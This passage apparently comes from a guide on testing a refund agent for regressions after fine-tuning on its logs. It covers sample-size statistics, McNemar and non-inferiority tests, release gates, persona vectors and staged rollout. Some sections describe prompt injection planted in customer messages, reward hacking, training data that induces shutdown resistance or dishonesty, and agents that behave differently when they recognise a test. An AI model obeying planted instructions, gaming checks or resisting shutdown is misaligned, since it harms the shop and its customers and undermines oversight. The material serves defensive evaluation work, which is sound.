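Suppose both versions attempt the same *n* tasks once each. For each task, the shop subtracts the old result from the new one, which gives −1 if only the old version passed, +1 if only the new one passed and 0 if the results agree. If the results differ on a share *d* of the tasks, the average of these numbers has a standard error of about √(*d*/*n*). To detect a fall of size *f*, the shop needs

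$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, d}{f^2}$$

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, counting apparent rises as well as falls. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it detects a real fall of this size four times out of five. To detect a two-point fall when 10% of results differ, the test needs 7.84 × 0.10 / 0.02² = 1,960 tasks. The new version would then fail about 118 tasks that the old one passed and pass about 78 that the old one failed.

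The table shows the smallest fall that suites of other sizes can detect with the same power.

| Tasks | If 10% of results differ | If 20% of results differ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 200 | 6.3 points | 8.9 points |
| 500 | 4.0 points | 5.6 points |
| 1,000 | 2.8 points | 4.0 points |
| 1,960 | 2.0 points | 2.8 points |
| 7,840 | 1.0 point | 1.4 points |

The figures for 100 tasks are rough, because the formula works best when the fall is much smaller than the share of results that differ.

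The shop can estimate *d* before training by running the baseline twice. Some results will differ even though the agent hasn't changed, and a new version will usually add more differences. In the experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, the median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. If chance affects each task independently, two runs of the same agent would disagree on about 2 × 500 × 0.015² = 22.5% of tasks. At that level of noise, detecting a two-point fall takes about 4,400 tasks. The paper's calculation gives a similar total of 4,500 attempts, or about nine runs of its 500 tasks for each agent, and 36 runs for a one-point change.

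Repeating tasks takes less work than collecting new ones, but it reduces only the noise between runs. If the shop's 500 tickets include hardly any exchanges, running them nine times won't show how the agent handles exchanges. Miller set out methods for planning sample sizes in language-model tests in 2024. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) uses Miller's approximations in a study that repeats a single coding task 52 times for each combination it compares. This design measures the variation on that task very precisely but gives little information about other tasks.

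A small team with 200 test tasks can't detect a fall of two percentage points, but it can detect severe damage. Liu and colleagues found that a small Qwen model's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 99.0% to 69.9%. In a test of 50 such requests, that would be a drop from 49 or 50 refusals to about 35.

Slow declines are harder to detect. Measuring a drop of half a percentage point in a single round would take over 31,000 tasks, even if only 10% of results differ between the two versions. But if the agent loses half a point every month for a year, the total drop is six points, which 500 tasks would be enough to detect even if 20% of results differ. The shop should therefore keep its first baseline and compare every later version with it, as well as with the previous month's version.

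### Auditing the episodes

The shop should then check the training data, starting with its success labels. Staff read a random sample of kept episodes and judge each decision against the returns policy. If 16 labels in a sample of 200 are wrong, the estimated error rate is 8%, with a plausible range of about 4% to 12%. If none of the 200 are wrong, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

That remaining uncertainty matters because some models in Countdown-Code cheated on most problems after reinforcement learning, even though only 1.2% of the fine-tuning examples were hacks. At that rate, a sample of 200 episodes would contain no hacks about 9% of the time. Staff should also read some rejected episodes, since the seven-day rule throws out correct refusals and handovers.

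Datadog saved most of this labour by having its agent turn customers' feedback into proposed correct answers, which people then checked. Barton reports that the time per case fell by more than 95% in a week. The company compared the results with human judgements and sent low-confidence cases to a person. Still, if the agent helps write the answer key, its consistent mistakes can be marked as correct, so the shop should label at least part of its test set without the agent's help.

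#### Comparing the log with the kept episodes

The most informative audit may be a simple count of each behaviour before and after filtering. In the earlier example of suspicious claims, the agent handed over to staff in 90% of logged episodes but only 79% of kept ones. The share of each behaviour in the kept data is a rough forecast of how often the next version will show it.

The shop should count refusals, clarifying questions and handovers separately for each type of ticket. It should also compare the kept tickets with current traffic. A summer log may contain few tickets about returning unwanted gifts, which customers do in January, and may contain no requests for another customer's address. The shop can then add episodes of the rare or missing kinds, or at least make sure the regression suite covers them.

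#### Instructions planted by outsiders

Anyone who can write to the refund agent can put text into its logs. A customer might write in a complaint that the agent should approve every claim that mentions a certain phrase. The same instruction could arrive in an attachment or a product review that the agent reads through a tool. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

If the agent obeys an instruction planted in a message or tool result and pays the claim, the customer stays silent and the filter keeps the episode. Masking excludes the planted text from the loss, but fine-tuning on the episode still makes the agent more likely to obey such instructions. The shop should search messages and tool results for text addressed to the assistant and remove the episodes in which the agent complied. Episodes in which it ignored the instruction and handled the claim properly are worth keeping,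 because training on them reinforces the right response.

Recent evidence suggests an attacker may not need many episodes. In Countdown-Code, a few hacks were enough, although no outsider had planted them. Ye and colleagues changed a small model's behaviour with training sets of only about 150 examples, though the model trained on nothing else.

Random sampling is a poor defence against so few episodes. If an outsider has planted 20 among 7,000, a sample of 200 will miss all of them 56% of the time. The shop can limit the number of episodes it takes from any one customer and look closely at groups of tickets with the same unusual wording. It still needs to run the tests after training, because the experiment with the deletion habit showed that harmless-looking data can carry traits that no audit has detected.

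#### Personal data

Refund logs contain names, addresses and payment details. Zhou lists two separate risks: the software may keep sensitive logs longer than the company is allowed to, and a model may memorise private details and repeat them to someone else.

The training loss shows when memorisation is most likely. Suppose the agent looks up a 16-digit account number and copies it into a refund request. With the lookup result in its context, copying is easy, so the digits add almost nothing to the loss. If the shop deletes the lookup result to shorten the episode, the model has to guess, and each digit gets a probability of about 0.1. The number then adds about 37 to the loss, which the model can reduce only by memorising the number. Repeated passes over the same episodes make memorisation more likely.

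The safest approach is to replace personal details before training. An agent trained on blank placeholders may start writing "Dear [NAME]" to customers. Invented details work better, as long as the shop uses the same ones throughout an episode so that the agent still learns to copy them correctly. Replacing the details before training also makes it much easier to honour a customer's later request for deletion.

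### Predicting side effects from the data

An audit can only find problems that its readers recognise. Ye and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic in which a dataset for teaching business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest, a side effect discovered after deployment. To study such effects, they used automated searches to build 6,575 training sets that look ordinary but each cause one of eight target behaviours, such as acting distressed or resisting shutdown. One set contains everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised.

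They then asked machine-learning researchers to read some of these sets and predict the effect. After excluding four people who failed an attention check, they had 21 participants and 168 predictions. Many sets caused several of the eight behaviours, so a random guess would have been right half the time. The participants were right 63% of the time, and the language model GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time.

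Part of the model's lead came from often answering "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the sets caused. Giving that answer every time would have been right about as often as the human experts were. When only the intended behaviour counted as correct, the model was still clearly ahead, scoring 57% to the experts' 21%, where chance would give 12.5%. Asking a strong model to predict side effects also costs the shop very little.

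The searches selected these datasets for being hard to predict, so the results don't show how often ordinary logs have side effects. The datasets were also small and synthetic, and contained single replies instead of multi-step episodes. Some did not produce the same effect when the researchers trained on them again.

#### Persona vectors

Another approach looks at the model's internal activity instead of the text. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues represented character traits, such as a tendency to flatter, as directions in that activity. A developer collects replies that show the trait and replies that don't, then subtracts the average activity for the second group from the average for the first. The result is a vector *v*. The developer can then run the training data through the untrained model, record the activity *h(e)* for each example *e*, and measure how far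 it points in the trait's direction:

$$s(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{e \in D} \frac{h(e)\cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

A high *s* suggests that training on the dataset *D* will strengthen the trait. The refund shop could compare *s* for the kept episodes with *s* for its whole log. As shown earlier, training on the unfiltered log would, on average, leave the agent's behaviour unchanged, so the difference in *s* measures what the filter adds. Nobody seems to have tested this on a working agent's logs.

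Tests by other researchers have produced mixed results. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) rebuilt the vector for "evil" from 1,000 pairs of replies to detect models becoming broadly misaligned. Two versions of the detector each had a false-alarm rate of 8.4%, and they missed 14.7% and 16.6% of real cases. If one training run in twenty were harmful, only about a third of the better version's alarms would be real. A monitor that followed seven traits did better. These results come from checks on models during fine-tuning, so they don't measure how well the vector predicts problems from the data alone.

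*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) used persona vectors for eight undesirable traits to compare two training datasets that taught a model the same false facts in different ways. The vectors had separated examples perfectly in an earlier check, but only the one for sycophancy, or flattering agreement, distinguished the two datasets on every fact. According to the paper, this method can't flag a problem that nobody anticipated, because it looks only for traits chosen in advance. The shop could build a vector for flattery, but to build one for "pays without checking", it would first have to think of that as a trait.

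Each vector may not represent a single trait, either. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) used the vectors to change models' behaviour and concluded that they may be partly entangled with refusals. A shift along the flattery vector might therefore also reflect a change in how readily the agent refuses.

#### Simulating training

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to predict, without choosing a trait vector, how a model would behave after training. They averaged the model's internal activity over the training examples and added a multiple of that average to its activity while it answered test questions. Their training sets looked harmless but, like the number sequences in the owl experiment, were designed to pass on a preference. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

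| Preference | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions are close. For Reagan, the method predicted the right direction but greatly underestimated the change, and for New York it predicted the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues also tried several multiples of the average and reported the best result, but a developer can't know which multiple is best before training. Every example in their datasets carried the preference, and they did not test mixtures with ordinary data. In the refund shop's log, a few bad episodes would barely change the average.

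For the panda data, the method took about seven and a half minutes on one processor, and training took 42 minutes. Prediction saves only about half an hour for a small model, so the shop would learn more by training a trial version and testing it. Prediction is more useful when training takes much longer or when there are many datasets to choose from.

Goodfire, a company that develops tools for inspecting models, reports stronger results for another kind of training, direct preference optimisation. It says it can predict which behaviours this training will strengthen or weaken, and trace each change to the data responsible. It reports that its predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in what the model later learned, but this figure may not apply to fine-tuning on successful episodes only.

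### Setting limits in advance

Before training, the team should write down what results would stop a release. A model can improve on most tests and still get worse at something important, so an overall score isn't enough. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports better results than Opus 4.7 on nearly all capability tests, but somewhat less resistance to prompt injection in several agent settings. Anthropic says its additional safeguards close that gap in practice. At Datadog, adding the name of the affected service to the agent's starting information helped with a few test cases but made other investigations worse, and no test failed.

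The refund shop might set these limits:

| Slice | Largest change allowed |
|---|---|
| Correct decisions, all tickets | Fall of 2 points |
| Correct answers to warranty questions | Fall of 5 points |
| Legitimate requests refused | Rise of 1 point |
| Policy checked before payment | No fall |
| Suspicious claims handed to staff | No fall |
| Requests for another customer's data refused | No fall |
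| Planted instructions ignored | No fall |

For the first three, the limit should apply to the whole range of plausible values, because a small suite can miss a real fall. With 1,960 tasks and 10% of results differing, the 95% margin of error is about 1.4 points either way, so a measured fall of half a point would meet the two-point limit. With 200 tasks the margin is 4.4 points, so even if the two scores were identical, the true fall could be more than four points. A team with so few tasks has to accept a looser limit or collect more tasks.

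"No fall" also needs a practical definition. Suppose the baseline wrongly releases another customer's data in 1% of attempts. In a slice of 50 such requests, even an unchanged agent would fail at least once about 40% of the time. The shop can run the baseline ten times, use only the tasks it passes every time, and stop after any new failure until someone has read the episode and rerun the task. This check can still miss rare failures. If the new version makes 300 attempts without a failure, its true failure rate on requests like these is probably below 1%, provided the attempts cover a wide range of requests.

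The shop also shouldn't set too many limits. With 20 independent slices and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, at least one alarm would go off 64% of the time even if the agent had not changed, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

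## Comparing the new version with the old

After training, the shop runs both versions on the same 500 refund tickets, with the same prompt, tools and saved records. The old version handles 400 correctly and the new one 418, a gain of 3.6 percentage points. The new version fixes 40 of the old one's errors but mishandles 22 tickets that the old one got right. Among the 60 tickets where the agent should deny a refund, it fixes only two errors and introduces 18.

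| Tickets | Both right | Fixed | Broken | Both wrong | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 378 | 40 | 22 | 60 | 80.0% | 83.6% |
| 60 that the agent should deny | 30 | 2 | 18 | 10 | 80.0% | 53.3% |
| The other 440 | 348 | 38 | 4 | 50 | 80.0% | 87.7% |

The new version scores nearly 8 points higher than the old on most tickets but 27 points lower on denying refunds. This drop isn't visible in the average because denials make up only 12% of the suite. They lower the overall score by 3.2 points, while the other tickets raise it by 6.8.

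The average also gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose a wrongly paid claim costs the shop $40 and any other mistake costs $4. If the agent pays the 16 additional claims it should have denied, the shop loses $640, while the 34 mistakes the agent avoids elsewhere save $136. The version with the higher score would cost the shop about a dollar more per ticket.

### Testing the difference

McNemar's test uses only the tickets whose result changed. If the two versions were equally good, a changed ticket would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like a coin toss. With *f* fixed tickets and *b* broken ones, the test statistic is

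$$\chi^2 = \frac{(f-b)^2}{f+b} = \frac{(40-22)^2}{62} \approx 5.2$$

Two equally good versions would produce a value at least this large about 2% of the time (p ≈ 0.02), so the overall gain is probably real. The denials have only 20 changed tickets, so it is better to calculate the coin-toss odds exactly. A split at least as uneven as 18 to 2 has a probability of about 0.0004. Even if the shop had searched 20 slices and multiplied this probability by 20 to allow for the search, the result would still be below 0.01.

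Both versions face the same tickets, so pairing their results by ticket removes the variation in difficulty. If the shop instead compared the two overall scores as if they came from separate sets of tickets, it would get p ≈ 0.14 and might conclude that nothing had changed.

The test can't show which of the 22 broken tickets are real regressions, since some results change by chance between runs. The shop should run both versions five more times on all 62 changed tickets and leave out the first run, because it was used to choose those tickets. Rerunning only the new version on its failures would be misleading, because it will pass some by luck and staff may then dismiss those failures. If the old version passes a ticket all five times and the new one never does, that is a regression. If both pass it three times out of five, the difference in the first run was probably luck.

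McNemar's test also assumes that the tickets are independent. If ten customers with the same faulty kettle all get the wrong answer, the test would count ten regressions when the shop has found only one.

### Showing that nothing got much worse

A release decision usually depends on a different question from the one McNemar's test answers. The shop needs evidence that the new version is not worse by more than a margin it chose in advance. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. The difference *D* between the versions on *n* tickets, and its standard error, are

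$$D = \frac{f-b}{n}, \qquad \text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(f+b) - \frac{(f-b)^2}{n}}$$

The 95% range is *D* plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and the new version passes if the whole range lies above the limit. For all 500 tickets, the range is a gain of 0.5 to 6.7 points, so the new version passes easily if the limit is a two-point fall. For the 60 denials, the range is a fall of 14 to 40 points.

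The two tests can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose the new version fixes three of 100 warranty questions and breaks four. McNemar's statistic is 0.14, which gives no evidence of a difference. But the range runs from a fall of 6.2 points to a gain of 4.2, so the shop can't rule out a fall of more than the five points it allowed for warranty questions.

#### Success on every attempt

Two versions with similar averages can differ in how reliable they are. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the chance that the agent gets task *i* right on one attempt, the chance that it gets the task right in all *k* attempts, averaged over *n* tasks, is

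$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i^{\,k}$$

Pass@k, used earlier, looks similar but requires only one success in *k* attempts. Suppose the old version gets the same 80% of tickets right every time and always gets the rest wrong, while the new version has an 85% chance of getting any given ticket right on each attempt. The average rises by five points, but pass^4 falls from 80% to 52%. The shop could send the old version's known weak cases to staff, but it can't do this with the new version's errors, which could happen on any ticket.

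If *c* of *m* runs of a task succeed, the shop should estimate pass^k by dividing the number of ways to choose *k* of the successes by the number of ways to choose *k* of the runs. This estimate is unbiased, whereas raising the observed success rate to the power *k* gives too high a figure on average. For *k* = 4, six successes in eight runs give an unbiased estimate of 15/70, or 21%, while the simple power gives 32%.

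### What to compare besides success

The agent's behaviour can change even on tickets that stay in the "both right" column. For example, the new version might correctly pay a valid claim without looking up the policy. The shop should therefore compare several kinds of behaviour on the same inputs.

| Measure | How to compare it | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and harmful completions | On harmful requests and similar legitimate ones | Weaker refusals, greater skill or too much refusing |
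| Tool choice | Whether each version looks up the order and policy before paying | Skipped checks |
| Irreversible actions | Every payment, deletion and sent message | Rare but costly mistakes |
| Questions asked | On ambiguous and clear requests separately | Guessing, or putting off the work |
| Number of steps | Only on tickets that both versions get right | Wasted work or shortcuts |
| Off-task skills | On warranty questions and other work absent from the training data | Forgetting |

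McNemar's test works for any of these that have a yes-or-no answer. Suppose that, among the 378 tickets both versions got right, only the old version made the policy check on 45, and only the new version made it on five. The statistic is 32, which is very strong evidence of a change that the success scores don't show.

An agent that gives up early on difficult tickets takes fewer steps on average, which could look like greater efficiency. The table therefore compares step counts only on tickets that both versions get right.

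#### Regressions in fine-tuned code models

*ReCatcher* (Abbassi, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule to the speed of computer programs, comparing it only when the old and new models have both written correct code. It tests code models before and after an update. Each model writes ten Python solutions to every task in two test sets, HumanEval+ (164 short algorithm problems) and BigCodeBench (1,140 more realistic programming tasks). Automatic tests check whether the code works, some tools inspect its structure without running it, and others measure its running time and memory use.

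Two of the updates were versions of the open models CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder fine-tuned on exercises in Kotlin, a different programming language. The table shows how many percentage points the score on each problem rose or fell.

| Model and test set | Incorrect code | Syntax errors | Unnecessary "else" statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, HumanEval+ | −1.95 | +12.93 | −16.22 |
| CodeLlama, BigCodeBench | −3.41 | +0.69 | −1.90 |
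| DeepSeek-Coder, HumanEval+ | −14.94 | +1.04 | −7.87 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, BigCodeBench | −9.32 | +3.44 | −0.10 |

In all four comparisons, incorrect code became less common and syntax errors became more common. If every solution with a syntax error also failed its tests, CodeLlama's other failures on HumanEval+ must have fallen by about 15 percentage points. Fine-tuning on Kotlin seems to have improved the model's logic but damaged its Python syntax. A developer who checked only the share of correct solutions would have seen a small improvement and missed the large increase in syntax errors.

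The choice of test set can determine whether the new version looks better or worse than the old one. When other developers merged CodeLlama with Llama 2, a general-purpose model, incorrect code rose by 18.72 points on HumanEval+ but fell by 6.71 on BigCodeBench. These are older models that wrote single answers, and both fine-tuned models learned from the same Kotlin exercises, so the sizes of these effects don't reliably predict what will happen to an agent trained on its own episodes.

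### Choosing the slices

The shop found the problem with denials because it tested them as a separate group. Ma, Yang and Kästner made an early case for regression testing of language models in 2023, when they found that a provider's unannounced updates often made existing prompts work less well. Echterhoff and colleagues later gave the name "negative flips" to cases that an older model got right and a newer one gets wrong. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, review this work and propose grouping tests by the kind of harm a failure would cause, with a separate limit for each group.

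Chishti and colleagues tried this on seven Claude models, running each of 25 programming prompts three to five times. Database and login functions stayed stable across models, but tasks with a strict output format did not. One model wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and another wrapped its output in data the prompt had not requested. This was a small manual trial through a chat website, and they leave open how to set the limits and how many runs are enough.

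Grouping by risk depends on someone anticipating the risk. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) instead builds slices automatically from an agent's logs. It uses 500 software issues that an agent had to fix, and describes each episode by ten signals, such as the share of steps spent on testing. A search program then groups issues with similar signals and mostly the same outcome into slices of about ten. The table shows what happened after two model changes and two prompt changes.

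| Change | Issues solved | Slices that got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% → 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Opus | 71.4% → 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| First prompt change | 56.4% → 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| Second prompt change | 37.8% → 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

In three of the four cases, the overall score rose while some slices declined. But a slice counts as worse if even one more of its issues fails. If an agent's results change by chance on 20% of issues, then with ten issues per slice, about 35% of slices would look worse on a second run of the same agent. That is more than the 13% to 25% that declined in the three successful updates, so these counts don't show any real regression.

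CASPER adds to the problem by grouping issues partly by whether the old version solved them. Some slices therefore collect lucky successes, and these slices will tend to look worse on any rerun. The shop can avoid this by defining slices from what the ticket requires, before it sees any results. It can still search the broken tickets for something they have in common, but it should confirm any pattern on new tickets.

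CASPER may be more useful for saving time. It runs the new version on a few issues from each slice and ranks the slices by how likely performance on them is to have dropped, so that a developer can test the most likely ones first. Muse and colleagues report that this worked better than a random order, which is a weak baseline.

### How release gates perform

A release gate is a fixed rule for deciding from test results whether a new version may replace the old one. The most relevant evidence is from *AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026), which describes a system that repeatedly revises an agent's prompt and code, though not its weights. Its gate uses the fixed and broken cases instead of the average score. On a set of tool-use tasks, it accepted a revision that fixed 38 cases and broke four, but rejected one that fixed 42 and broke 28, even though the second would have produced a net gain of 14 cases.

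Zhang also ran the system without the gate on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites. The final test score was 35.0% without the gate and 34.2% with it, so the score alone gave no reason to use one. However, 14.8% of previously successful cases broke without the gate, compared with 3.1% with it.

The difference in test scores is too small to show that the gate lowers performance. The paper's main results give 35.5% for the full system on the same tasks, which differs from 34.2% by more than the score without the gate did. The difference in broken cases is much larger, but Zhang measured it on the development tasks, where the gate directly limited the number of broken cases. The result shows that a gate can reject harmful revisions without much loss of average performance, but it doesn't show how many regressions would appear on new tasks.

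#### Two perfect scores and a failed release

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) follows a company's marketing assistant through four weeks of development, with 38 test runs and more than 20 internal releases. The gate set limits for task success, response time, safety, memory of earlier messages and citation of required sources. It rejected two runs. In both, the assistant succeeded at every task but gave sources for only half the answers that required them.

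Both versions would have passed the gate without the rule on sources. But they were the first two runs of the study, and the analysis counts them as severe failures because of that same rule. It therefore provides no independent evidence, such as user complaints, that rejecting them was right.

The gate also used fixed minimum scores, which can allow large declines. Between two consecutive runs of 106 tests each, task success fell from 97.2% to 91.5%, with six more failures. The second run still passed the gate because the minimum was 80%. The next run scored 96.2%, so chance may explain much of the fall, but the gate had no rule for checking this. A paired comparison would have shown which tests passed in the first run but failed in the second, and which of those were worth rerunning.

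#### Testing the gate itself

A developer can test a gate by giving it a version with a known fault. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) did this with altered prompts on two sets of tickets. One alteration cut the share of answers that followed policy by 97 and 93 percentage points, a drop almost any gate would catch. A subtler one improved ticket routing by seven points on one set but lowered policy compliance by eight. The gate blocked both versions. The refund shop could take its old prompt, remove the instruction to check the policy, run the suite and see whether its gate blocks that version.

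If the gate approves the faulty version, the shop may need different test tickets rather than more checks on the ones it has. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) tested gates for programs that a language model had repaired after an outside software library changed. With typical inputs, a gate that applied every available check still let through 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding one input that exercised the documented change reduced this to 6.5%. The stricter gate rejected hardly any correct repairs.

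A separate model that had not seen the program could also write such inputs from the library's release notes. With three such inputs per task, the gate let through 7.0% of the wrong repairs. The refund shop's equivalent of release notes is its comparison of the log with the kept episodes. If that comparison shows that the filter removed most correct denials, the suite needs plenty of tickets that the agent should deny.

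### How small losses add up

If the gate allows each new version to score up to two points below the one before it, six versions in a row could each lose two points and pass, taking the agent from 80% to 68%. Applying the same limit relative to the original version would stop the decline in the second round, when the score reached 76%.

Each new version still needs to be compared with the previous one as well as the original. If the agent had improved to 90% by the fifth round, a fall to 82% in the sixth would still leave it above the original. If the shop compared it only with the original, it would release a version much worse than the one its customers were using.

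Losses can also build up without changing the average score. If every round fixes ten tickets and breaks ten others, as many as 60 tickets that the original version handled correctly may fail after six rounds. A ticket-by-ticket comparison with the original version would reveal these failures, but not the loss of anything the agent learned later. If the shop trained the agent in the second round to ask for a photograph of the damage, the tests written for that change have to run in every later round too.

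*Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) tested a partial version of this approach. A language model studies a smaller model's failures in use, builds training data to correct them, retrains the smaller model and decides whether to accept the result. Each training run starts from the original model and includes some examples from the previous training set. A new version can fail at most two examples that were previously correct, and the system checks this on both the current test set and the previous round's.

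Atreja and colleagues argue that this rule prevents performance from declining over successive rounds. But two broken examples per round can add up to 12 after six rounds, and a skill tested in the first round could disappear in the fourth without affecting results on either set the system checks. The shop should keep using all its earlier suites, not only the latest two.

A limit of two broken examples is also too strict for an agent whose results vary between runs. If two runs of an unchanged agent disagree on 50 of 500 tickets, about 25 will go from right to wrong by chance, and the gate would reject almost every release. The shop could instead count only tickets that the old version passes every time, as it does for its "no fall" limits, and that the new version fails in at least three of five attempts.

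The experiments used logs in which the share of deliberately misleading examples rose from 15% to 40% over three stages. On school mathematics, Qwen3-8B improved from 75.9% to 81.2% under Pioneer Agent but fell from 71.6% to 64.7% with simple retraining on all the logs. Pioneer Agent finished at least 16.5 points ahead of simple retraining in all seven scenarios.

Most of this advantage may not come from the regression check. Pioneer Agent also filtered out misleading examples, wrote new ones, could train twice at each stage and kept the old version if the new one was worse, so its score could hardly fall. In a separate experiment where every example had a correct label, Pioneer Agent scored 72.2% on 572 questions, compared with 71.2% for training on clean data alone, a difference of about six answers. The tasks were also single questions, such as mathematics problems and summaries, rather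 than episodes with many steps.

Rerunning every old suite becomes expensive. With 500 new test tickets a month, the shop would have 6,000 after a year, and running both versions five times on each ticket would take 60,000 episodes. If the graders and tools haven't changed, the shop could reuse the old versions' saved results and run only the new version on a sample from each older suite. If the new version seems to do worse on one of the samples, staff can run the rest of that suite.

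### When the suite gives a wrong answer

#### Tests that age

A regression suite reflects the shop's work at the time staff wrote the tests. When the returns policy changes, staff have to correct the expected answers and score both versions again. Otherwise, the new version will lose marks for following the new policy and appear to have regressed.

Zhou recommends keeping a fixed suite of tests and running it whenever the model, the prompt or the documents behind the system change. The tests check that the outputs still meet the same requirements, such as giving correct facts and not leaking private data. The outputs don't have to match the old ones word for word.

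Adding new tests makes scores harder to compare over time. The marketing assistant's success rate fell as its test suite grew from 59 to 133 tests. Maiorano attributes the fall to harder tests, but the trend alone can't establish whether the assistant also got worse. The company could have separated the two explanations by running an early version on the later tests. Other tests were too easy to measure progress. The assistant scored 100% on remembering earlier messages in all 38 runs, so that part of the suite could detect a serious failure but not further improvement.

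No test suite can cover every habit that training might change. An ordinary ability test, for instance, would not have counted OpenAI's goblins as mistakes. Staff may notice such a change if they read a random sample of paired answers from the two versions.

#### Unreliable graders

Staff can't grade thousands of episodes every month, so a language model usually does some of the work. If *q* is the true share of correct decisions, *s* the chance that the grader accepts a correct one and *w* the chance that it accepts a wrong one, the measured score is

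$$m = qs + (1-q)w$$

Suppose *s* is 95% and *w* is 15%. A true fall of five points then appears as a fall of four. Training can cause a more serious problem if it changes the agent's style. If the new version writes more confident replies, the grader might accept 25% of its wrong decisions instead of 15%. With 80% of decisions correct in both versions, the measured score would still rise by two points.

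Maiorano compared a language-model judge with the release gate on 60 cases. Their agreement was only 0.13, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This doesn't necessarily mean the judge was poor, because it saw only the text of the replies and so couldn't detect slow responses or requests sent to the wrong part of the system. It also found faults in the content that the gate had missed. The refund shop should likewise use software to check tool calls and payments, and use the model only to judge wording.

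The grader also shouldn't get details of how the agent works. Zhang's system uses a language model to describe failures, and normally hides the agent's prompt and code from it. When Zhang gave the model both, the share of successful cases that later failed rose from 3.1% to 6.7%. Success on the development tasks rose from 78.5% to 83.5%, but the score on separate test tasks fell from 34.2% to 32.5%. This is one experiment, but it suggests that the system had begun to fit the agent to the development tasks. For the same reason, the shop should hide from its grader which version wrote each reply.

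Human reviewers help most by reading the changed tickets. In the opening example there are only 62, compared with 1,000 episodes in total. Reviewers should also read some of the tickets marked as unchanged, because a grader that accepts the new version's mistakes will put those mistakes in the "both right" column.

#### Agents that recognise a test

A test suite is also misleading if the agent behaves differently during testing. Test tickets often contain clues, such as a customer named "Test User", sequential order numbers or tools that return results instantly. Even a small model can adjust its behaviour to background details, as Williams and colleagues found with their simulated users.

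The shop could accidentally teach its agent to tell tests from real use. Suppose it adds correct refusals to the training data, as suggested earlier, but all the harmful requests come from a test environment and contain the same invented names and order numbers. The new version may learn to refuse requests that look like these. It would then score very well on similar test requests, but might still give a former partner's address to a real customer who asks for it.

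The shop can look for such a difference by replaying real tickets in its test environment. Suppose the agent checks the policy before 97% of payments in the suite, but staff who read 300 live episodes find that it did so in only 88%. The live tickets may differ from the suite's, so the shop should restore the records for those 300 tickets and rerun the same version on them in the test environment. If the agent now checks the policy 96% of the time, the gap must come from something about the test environment, not from the tickets.

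The cause may be a clue that lets the agent recognise the test, or an ordinary fault such as a policy tool that works better in the test than in real use. To find out, the shop can make the test more realistic one detail at a time, for example by replacing the invented names or adding normal delays, and see when the agent's behaviour changes. It can also search the agent's reasoning for remarks about being tested, but finding none would prove little, because a model can respond to a clue without mentioning it.

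## Releasing, watching and rolling back

Even a realistic test suite can't show the shop how customers will react to the new version, because the saved tickets contain only customers' replies to the old one. It also can't show how often faults will occur in ordinary traffic, because staff chose which tickets to include. The shop can learn about both by releasing the new version in stages. The times in the table assume 10,000 tickets a month.

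| Stage | What it can detect | What it misses | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying last month's tickets with no real effects | How often each behaviour occurs on an ordinary mix of tickets | Customers' reactions, new kinds of ticket | A day or two |
| Running beside the old version | Problems with today's tickets and live tools, delays, costs | Customers' reactions | One week |
| Serving 5% of customers | Complaints, repeat contacts, large changes in outcomes | Small changes, most rare faults | Five weeks |
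| Serving everyone | Rarer faults, slow changes in how customers behave | Anything the shop doesn't measure | No end date |

### Replaying recent tickets

To run a replay, the shop draws a random sample of recent tickets, removes the old version's work and has the new version handle them in a test environment, where payments change only a copy of the records. If a fault affects a share *p* of tickets, about 3/*p* replays give a 95% chance of producing it at least once. Replaying all 10,000 tickets would probably produce any fault that affects more than one ticket in 3,300, but a grader would still have to notice it.

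OpenAI has tested how well replays predict a model's behaviour after release. In December 2025, its researchers described evaluations built from production conversations. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.5 system card that its earlier research could predict whether bad behaviour would become much more common. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) then ran a larger test in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They cut off old conversations after a user's message and had the next model write the reply. A grading model checked the replies for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about tool results, and the researchers later applied the same grading to the new model's real traffic.

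Replays correctly predicted the direction of change more often than the difficult prompts that OpenAI normally uses to test new models. Among types of forbidden content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replays were right about 12 of 13 changes, and the difficult prompts were right about seven. With smaller changes included, replays were right about 20 of 27 and the difficult prompts about 16. Predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but this is partly because some behaviours are far more common than others in every model.

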